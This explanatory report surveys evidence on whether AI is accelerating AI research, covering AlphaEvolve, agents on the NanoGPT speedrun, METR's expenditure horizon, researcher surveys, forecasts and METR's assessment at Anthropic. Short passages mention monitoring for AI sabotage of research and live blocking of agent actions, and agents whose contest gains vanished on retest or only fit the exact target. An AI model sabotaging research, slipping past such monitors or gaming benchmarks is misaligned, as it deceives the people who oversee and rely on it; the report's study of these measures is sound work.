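| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps choose training runs and divide up chips | Answers are subjective and commercially sensitive |
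| Records of how researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Privacy, and time spent is not output |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the same work | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Division of compute between uses | Growth in the chips that run AI researchers | Companies need a way to classify each use |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether compute is replacing labor | Also rises if companies simply buy more chips |
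| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much independence AI has | Permission does not show how often AI uses it |

The other four concern human oversight. Companies would test whether their monitoring catches an AI instructed to sabotage research, and whether models misbehave. They would also track defects in AI-written work and real attempts by AI to subvert research. Anthropic's September measurements include some related data. Its live monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August.

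Records of how engineers spend their time would help most with Kwa's conversion. The 45x figure implies an uplift of about 5x if engineers now spend about a fifth of their time on code, and almost 7x if they still spend half. Neither number would be reliable without a separate check on how much the new code is worth.

The yearly fall in required compute is closer to what the takeoff models need, because it measures software progress directly. To estimate the speedup, a company would have to compare the rate before and after it adopted coding agents, and account for better data and larger training runs. Chan and colleagues warn that leading companies might publish this measure to advertise their research while lagging companies keep it private.

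A stable or growing research staff would not show that AI was contributing little. Human labor may become more valuable as AI automates the work around it, so a company might keep hiring researchers until automation is almost complete.

OpenAI has begun publishing some of these measures. Its November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), has sections on how researchers divide their time, on agent use relative to labor costs, and on OpenAI's own version of the ECI. But evidence from inside the companies still depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases", as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put it in *When AI Builds AI*.

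Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive measures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can check its figures. As of October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a level at which any of the automation measures they publish would trigger limits on their research, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

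## What has AI already improved in the training of AI?

Several AI systems have already made training runs faster. These speedups are easier to verify than speedups in researchers' work, because anyone with the same hardware can time a training run. At the companies with the largest models, the known gains are small compared with the normal pace of progress.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented case comes from Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

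1. It takes an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other past attempts and their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores it, with cheap tests first so that bad programs fail early.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

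One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, the low-level code that runs a computation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the size, using half of the matrix shapes engineers had collected. On the other half, its rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same two figures.

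The gain shrank because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training time. A kernel that is 23% faster takes 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the whole run, the kernel took up about 5% of the run, and even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than about 5%.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows by about 0.3% a day, so a 1% gain equals three or four days of normal progress. To double the pace of software progress, AI would have to find another gain of that size every three or four days. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say such gains take months to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve. But AlphaEvolve also did in days what had taken engineers months, freeing them for other work.

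AlphaEvolve's other early results were similar in size. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power. Another kernel, for a model that Google runs at large scale, became 32% faster.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a task that used to take people months. The announcement gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports much larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger trained and ran some of its models about four times as fast. Google's engineers had probably left much less waste in Gemini's code for AlphaEvolve to remove.

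### Agents that run their own experiments

AlphaEvolve needs an engineer to set up each problem. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent more freedom, letting it repeatedly change the training code of a small language model, train the model for about five minutes on one chip and check the result. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

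Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them when tuning the model by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. Most were small adjustments, such as new constants for the optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's parameters during training. Some only changed the random seed, so any gain from them may be due to chance.

Other systems have beaten expert code on narrower problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model on a problem while searching for solutions. It wrote a version of a kernel from the protein-structure model AlphaFold that was at least 15% better than the best human versions. Expert kernel engineers thought it used a similar strategy to the best human solutions but executed it better.

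OpenAI, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), says that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that predicts a large model's next words so that the large model can check several at once. OpenAI reports that the resulting improvements made text generation over 15% more efficient. This lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it does not by itself make the next model cheaper to train to a given level. In the quoted statement, OpenAI does not say how much of the work people did.

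### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model starts as a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and must learn to predict unseen web text to a fixed accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants may change almost everything else, and every record comes with its code.

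METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Much of this came from catching up with known research. Directly imported techniques made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques added another factor of 3.0, and new inventions another factor of 1.6. New inventions became more common after the first 20 records, when they made up a third of the total.

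AI agents shared credit with people for four of the 77 records. Two of these sped up training by only about 1% each. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, well short of the contest's best human idea, an optimizer called Muon. Muon cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models, such as Kimi K2. One agent did find a bug that people had missed for months, in which the code silently ignored a setting.

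The four records are weak evidence about what agents can do, because nobody has published how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. METR did find the records no shallower than a typical recent human record.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a better idea of the resources required. It covers a separate track of the contest, in which contestants mainly change the optimizer and its settings and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on it for two weeks, using about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990.

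Newer models have made larger improvements, but so have people. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, agents started from 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. Half of its improvement came in the first day, and the other half took another week.

Matching a published record is less impressive than setting a new one, because a model may have seen the solution in training. METR found signs of this when it started agents from an old version of the speedrun.

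### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare agents with people on problems like the speedrun. An agent usually makes faster progress than a person on a small budget and slower progress on a large one. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two would achieve the same improvement, so smaller budgets are better spent on the agent and larger ones on people.

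METR first estimated what it costs for people to make training 1% faster. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimates for all the records, corrected against the contributors' answers, gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

Agents based on six models then tried to improve a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 on its model and chips over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their code. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

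The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedups do not depend on this assumption, and they only match the gain from one or two typical human records. METR values all the human work on the speedrun since 2024 at about $250,000, so even a horizon of $3,300 is only about 1.3% of the total.

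The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached it. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the chips, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

METR's setup may have made the agents look expensive. The agents had constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower the cost without making the final speedup much larger. The test also didn't measure what a person could achieve with an agent's help.

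The human data are also evidence of how quickly research gets harder. The human labor needed for each 1% speedup hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β close to zero and a very high r in the growth equation. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, and its figures leave out most of the outside research that contributors drew on.

### Why the gains might fade

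Even if an agent can find a 1% improvement for less than a person would charge, a company might not be able to buy a hundred such improvements. Cunningham and Shetty explain why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent is like a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, so a second robot of the same height has few apples left to pick.

Their model divides the possible improvements into a share h that agents can reach and a remainder that only people can reach:

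share left = h × e^(−a × x_A − p × x_P) + (1 − h) × e^(−p × x_P)

Here x_A and x_P are the amounts spent on agents and people, and a and p are the rates at which each finds improvements. Suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find them twenty times as fast as people do for the same money (h = 0.3, a = 1, p = 0.05).

| Amount spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
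| 1 | 19% | 5% |
| 5 | 30% | 22% |
| 10 | 30% | 39% |
| 20 | 30% | 63% |

People outperform the agents once the budget exceeds about 7, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. A company that uses both should switch to people much earlier, after spending about 2 on agents. By then the agents have found most of what they can find, and the next dollar achieves more if it is spent on people.

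After the switch, each dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining waste as it would have without agents, so the agents bring a one-time jump but do not make later progress faster. In most models of the research loop, AI instead multiplies researchers' speed or adds researchers, so its effect lasts. Cunningham and Shetty leave out that kind of help. They also assume that human discoveries never create new work for agents, although a new optimizer like Muon gives agents new settings to tune.

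Gains can also fade because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In their example, training has two necessary components whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the components. This is Amdahl's law applied to the cost of training. If each component makes up half the cost and AI makes the second one free, overall efficiency only doubles. The table gives the overall gain for other cases.

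| Share of cost that AI can reduce | That part becomes 2 times as efficient | 10 times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03x | 1.05x | 1.05x |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 90% | 1.8x | 5.3x | 10x |

The AlphaEvolve kernel belongs in the first row. A component may also be close to a ceiling of its own.

This limit doesn't apply to every improvement. The compute used in a training run is the number of steps multiplied by the compute per step, so an optimizer that needs half as many steps halves the compute used for everything done in them. Fable 5's result on the optimizer track, 17% fewer steps, would therefore be worth far more than a faster kernel if it carried over to large models, but nobody has shown that it does.

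### Stronger models reach higher

Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to find improvements that the previous one could not. Progress would then come in jumps, though frequent releases could make it look smooth. If each jump produced a model that could make the next jump larger, progress would keep accelerating without human help. How likely that is depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain undiscovered.

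There is good evidence that newer models get better results. The older models METR tested achieved nothing on the speedrun, while the newest ones found real improvements. In Prime Intellect's test, the best run by Claude Opus 4.8 had closed 16% of the gap to the human record after 24 hours, compared with 36% for Opus 5 and 41% for Fable 5. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models.

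All of these tests have a score that a computer can check quickly. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do best on problems like this, including improving prompts and tools for existing models. They expect less from agents in the main training of large models, where testing an idea is slow and expensive. Agents have also done much worse when asked to invent a new training method.

### The public record of discoveries

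If AI were making algorithms improve much faster everywhere, public records should show it. METR looked for a change around January 2026 in seven series of algorithmic records, and in August it reported no clear acceleration in any of them.

| Series | Recent progress | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Steady since September 2025, after eight slow months | Five records, a fairly small share of the progress |
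| CIFAR-10 (training an image classifier quickly) | Latest accepted record cut the time by about 23% | Set the latest accepted record |
| Stockfish chess program | About 50 rating points a year, no faster than before | One 0.6% speed improvement |
| MIPLIB (a library of hard optimization problems) | Active, but no faster than before | None stated |
| Gurobi optimization software | Yearly gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 0.6% | None stated |
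| Hutter Prize for text compression | No new record since October 2023 | None stated |
| Theoretical speed limit for multiplying matrices | Tiny improvements, the last in 2024 | None |

The last three rows are weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. Gurobi publishes one main release a year, and METR's data end with the 2025 release. The other two records change so rarely that a few months without a new one mean nothing. The evidence against an acceleration therefore comes mainly from the first four rows, and METR considers two of those, NanoGPT and CIFAR-10, unclear. AI may also have helped with records that credit only people.

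METR found the result somewhat puzzling, given how easily AI systems seem to beat existing solutions to optimization problems. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply over the same period, and mathematical discoveries had probably accelerated too. One possible reason for the difference is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery than at others.

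Another possibility is that AI companies are making discoveries faster and keeping them secret. Google had used AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines for more than a year before announcing it in May 2025. If other companies wait as long, improvements that their AI systems found in early 2026 will not become public until 2027.

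## What do AI researchers expect to be automated?

Nearly all AI researchers interviewed since 2024 have said that AI will first take over the engineering work of writing code, running experiments and fixing bugs. They disagree about whether AI can also choose research problems and judge unclear results, and about how much automation would speed up research.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 published AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model, a routine research task, by 2028. Their estimate for machines outperforming people at every task did not reach 50% until 2047, nearly two decades later.

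### Engineering first

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits how much of their work AI would automate in the next five years. All eight expected automation to begin with engineering. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but these steps seemed to take far less time than coding and debugging, even for senior people.

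The researchers disagreed about how much of their work AI would automate. Two expected AI to have only a modest effect on research. Four expected useful assistants that could fully automate few tasks. The other two thought researchers would describe an experiment in plain language and have AI agents code and run it, which could automate at least half of researchers' current work.

Owen also described two test tasks. In one, an AI has to replace part of a language model's design with a version that needs less compute and measure the effect. In the other, it has to fix a timing bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight researchers thought that an AI able to do such tasks could automate work that takes up a large share of their hours, but six also doubted that AI would be able to do them soon. The optimists were closer to the truth, since two years later agents completed all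 the engineering in the six-day research projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave them.

One researcher raised another concern, which has held up better. When an agent reports that a method failed, either the idea or the agent's code could be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues found a version of this problem in the agents they tested, which gave up on reasonable ideas after weak tests.

### Five estimates for a fully automated company

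In March 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies (Forethought, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, 2025). The researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. They then estimated how long a given amount of AI progress would take.

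| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years (1.5x) | 30 years in 10 years (3x) |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months (3.3x) | No estimate |
| 3 | No estimate | 60 years in 3 years (20x) |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months (10x) | 10 years in 3 to 4 years (about 3x) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year (3x) | 10 years in 1 to 2 years (5x to 10x) |

Researchers 1 and 5 expected progress to keep speeding up, while researcher 4 expected a burst followed by a slowdown. This resembles the disagreement about whether r is above 1, although here the supply of chips also grows. One of the five argued that algorithmic progress would slow once the easy gains were gone, unless computing power grew to match. Another expected a discovery as important as the Transformer within three to ten years and thought AI labor would greatly speed up the search for it.

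Davidson and Houlden later estimated that software progress would be 2 to 32 times faster in the same scenario. The interview estimates, which Forethought summarizes as 2 to 20 times, are for capability as a whole. If software accounts for half of progress and compute growth stays the same, software would have to improve 3 to 39 times as fast to speed up overall progress by that much. The interviewees were therefore slightly more optimistic than the later model.

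Most of the five researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. Their estimates of the gain from better experiment design ranged from 10% to fivefold. One argued that many people are already very good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could be. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could help a lot.

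Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson found all five through their own professional networks, and think the group's views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Even among these five, the estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

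At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues report, tripling the pace of AI progress would require software to improve almost six times as fast, unless training compute also grew faster. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

METR then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability that the pace would triple before 2029 rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from disagreement about whether AI would become that capable. The experts considered a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

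High scores on day-long engineering tasks would have changed few minds, because many forecasters already expected them by 2027. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such scores might reveal little about real research because researchers have to work toward ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

With only 18 participants, the medians could easily have been different. METR also found signs that some participants understood the question differently from others.

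### What 25 researchers said in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, in which AI first gets very good at coding, then handles parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

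Fifteen researchers distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and both optimists and skeptics often expected the deciding to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is checking ideas, since AI can already generate plenty. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their training data, not what is exceptional. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the best ideas in advance.

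A researcher at a frontier company was more hopeful about the same skill, expecting human time to stop being a major limit once models could evaluate and rank their own answers. The researcher thought models had only recently begun to do this. Evaluation alone may not be enough, though, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly answered an AI reviewer's criticisms with caveats.

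### Forecasts made in 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a more confident forecast in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30% for 2027.

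Clark relied mainly on public benchmarks. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Agents were weaker at fine-tuning small language models to do well on standard tests. By April 2026, models tuned by the best agents averaged 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions tuned by people at AI companies. Clark concluded that AI could already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering.

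He did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas. His forecast depends on the view, which Anthropic shares, that AI advances mostly through routine engineering. If so, uncreative systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly. The 60% is therefore compatible with the much lower odds in METR's pilot. An AI could build its successor without human help but still have to wait for chips, so the pace might not triple.

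The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

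These dates are hard to reconcile with Clark's forecast if takeoff is fast. If AI could do all AI research by 2028 and takeoff then lasted a year or two, AI would outperform professionals at other desk work around 2030. The median expert must therefore expect AI research to be automated much later than Clark does, or expect a long delay before AI masters other jobs.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took a position between Clark's and the panel's. It predicted that Anthropic's forecast of extremely capable AI by early 2027 would be clearly wrong by mid-2027. But it said that by early 2027, AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast and succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 35% of the company's four- to eight-hour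 tasks without help, so they had not yet reached that success rate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

None of the forecasts of research acceleration can be checked yet, because their dates haven't arrived. The available record is mostly of forecasts about AI capabilities, which have usually been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

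The table also includes results from Epoch AI, which checked forecasts for the end of 2025, and from two LEAP surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one of the LEAP surveys. The last row comes from a 2024 survey in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
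|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
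| AI solves a famous open math problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The errors varied in size. Epoch AI found that forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and is the closest of these benchmarks to the work in question. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, which makes the jump in programming scores look less dramatic. But the error in mathematics was very large, and it matters for the argument about creativity. In May, Clark could cite only a few modest AI results in mathematics as signs of originality. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Mathematics may still be a poor guide to AI research, because proofs are either right or wrong and can be tested without chips.

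Todd attributes his errors partly to the faster growth in AI capabilities that began in 2024. In early 2025 he did not know whether it would last, so he often guessed a pace between the old and new trends. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The forecasting record is a good reason to expect AI to master research tasks sooner than the median forecast, but it is weaker evidence about how much research will speed up, because that also depends on chips and on the work left to people.

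"AI 2027" has been among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But this record covers only the period before the scenario's takeoff, so the large multipliers that produce the takeoff are still untested.

### Do lab staff know more?

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

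The interviewees had several explanations for this. A former lab researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. Others said that strong believers leave universities for the labs, and skeptics noted that the companies need to impress investors. One PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

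Todd's results favor the better-information explanation, since company leaders' forecasts came closest. But people who joined the labs because they were optimistic would also have looked accurate during a period of fast progress, whatever they learned there. Former lab researchers had the same inside experience but mixed views, which suggests that inside experience alone does not produce the labs' confidence. This is only a rough check, because there were just four of them and doubters may have been more likely to leave.

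*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between Anthropic's staff and American adults. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of what they now do at work, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Some of this difference probably reflects the jobs themselves, since AI is unusually good at software. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, though AI users tend to overestimate such savings. The staff were also more likely to think AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (91%, compared with 39% of the public), which is harder to explain by differences in their jobs.

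Lab and university researchers are also less sharply divided than they were in the 2025 interviews. In the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft join academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in arguing that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

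## Is frontier progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

METR found no clear acceleration in public records of algorithmic discoveries, but AI companies may keep their best discoveries secret. In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic, and later that month OpenAI released figures on how its models had improved since GPT-3.5. Both suggest that progress has sped up over the past year. AI's contribution is harder to determine because the companies' training methods, chips and staff also changed over that period.

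### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at the company, from August 12 to October 29. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models, mostly to analyze data.

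METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
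| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

A 1.9x speedup would mean Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. But the 1.4x estimate lies outside the main estimate's 95% interval, so the choice of models matters at least as much as statistical error. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

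The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The comparison period starts only a month before ECI scores began rising faster in April 2024, so the speedup METR found comes on top of the one that accompanied the first reasoning models.

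Some experts had expected a much smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks the result should have surprised nobody, since Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x six weeks earlier in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

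The redactions matter most for judging what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Its reasons are among the redacted material, as METR's Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Readers can compare the AECI trend with public benchmark scores, but they cannot check the basis for the 80% figure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and he suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

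Even the full report might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine them.

If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, less than the doubling a reader might infer from the 80% figure.

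### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

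The wording matters because a doubling is also Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of July 15, but they think those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

Cotra describes the threshold as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability to grow at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating research must be a plausible cause of the speedup. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, though she did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts.

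Her reading depends on the word "plausibly". METR's central figures are enough to support the claim that the pace has doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason, but they would fall slightly short if AI had to cause a full doubling by itself.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in all these estimates, so the public wording sounded more certain than the private analysis was. The public report did admit some doubt. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer captured model improvements.

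### From doubled progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimates the necessary labor uplift at about 10x, in three steps:

1. Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms had to supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
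2. She also assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. The speed of research then rises with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast requires a labor uplift of 4x to 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra assumes that the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of fast progress, she raises her estimate to about 10x and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

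A 10x uplift in Cotra's sense would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, not like giving each one the output of a ten-person team. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models. The actual uplift would be 8x if they overestimate as much as developers did in METR's 2025 trial.

The first two steps give very different answers when the inputs change. In this table, algorithms normally supply half of progress.

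| Speedup in capability due to AI | Required speedup in algorithmic progress | Labor uplift if experiment compute stays on trend | Labor uplift if experiment compute rises just as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 1.6x |
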